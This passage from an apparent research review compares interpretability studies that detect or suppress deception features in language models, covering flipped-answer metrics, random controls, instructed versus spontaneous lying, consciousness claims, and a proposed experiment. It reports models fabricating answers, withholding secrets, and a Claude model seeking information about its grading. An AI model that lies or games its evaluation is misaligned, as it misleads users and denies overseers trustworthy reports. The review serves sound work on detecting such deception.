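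Counting flipped answers is riskier. Among spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated, subtracting deception directions made it honest in 97% or 86% of cases, depending on the direction. Subtracting random directions did so in 35%. Yet the random directions barely changed the average fabrication score over all scenarios, probably because they also turned some honest answers into fabrications. Counting flips only among deceptive answers misses those changes. This is a serious problem for methods that select features by whether they flip an answer, including the one Lim and colleagues used.

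Even these controls, which were matched only by length, may disrupt the model too little. They raised perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to about 5.2, while the most effective deception directions raised it to between 7.3 and 9.1.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How researchers chose features or directions | What they measured | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | By label | Lying about a role in a game | None reported |
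| Berg and colleagues | By label | Claims of consciousness; true answers | None reported |
| Berg and Lulla | By contrast, and by label | Choices in imagined situations | None reported |
| Lim and colleagues | By tracing and flipped answers | Withholding a secret on instruction | Only features that had already passed selection |
| Luikham | By contrast | Fabrication and omission | Six random directions |

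Labels explain part of the disagreement. A feature for text about deception could be inactive during a lie and still change how a model describes itself. That would fit both results in Llama 3.3 70B, including the finding that the lies changed form but were still lies. Labels aren't always misleading, though, since Claude's "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for information about its grading.

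Whether the model was instructed to deceive also matters. Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 while the model was answering. A classifier trained on instructed deception detected only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Steering carried over much better, so the difference is a bigger problem for detecting lies than for changing them. The secret word is clearly a case of instructed deception, and the game is close to one because its prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

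The largest cause of the conflict is probably that the studies measured different outcomes. A false claim about a role, a popular misconception, a withheld password and a claim of consciousness have little in common beyond the word "deception". Nobody knows whether a model is conscious, so a change in its claims about consciousness can't show whether it became more honest. Missing controls matter most for small effects and flipped answers, and are less likely to explain the 80-point gap in consciousness claims.

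### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use one model and one SAE, and separate the subject of the text from the model's conduct:

| | Text about deception | Text about something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model lies | A false account of a fraud | A false delivery date |
| Model is honest | A true account of a fraud | A true delivery date |

The lies should be spontaneous, and the model should give the right answer when it has no reason to lie. A feature for deceptive conduct would be active in the top row, and a feature for the subject would be active in the left column. Researchers would then remove each feature while the model lies about delivery dates, with perhaps 100 runs per feature, and compare the results with those from removing random features that disturb the model equally. If removing a feature made the model honest about the dates but did not change its other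 answers, that would be strong evidence that the lies depended on that feature.

Tests on the same features could then settle much of the argument about consciousness. After the focusing prompt, researchers would suppress the features and ask questions with known answers, such as whether the model has hands. They would also reverse the original question and ask, "Are you without any experience?" If suppression only makes the model agreeable, it should say yes to all of these. If suppression makes the model talk like a person, it should claim to have both hands and experience. If the model correctly denied having hands but claimed experience under both wordings, the honesty reading would become more plausible, though the claim of experience could still be false.
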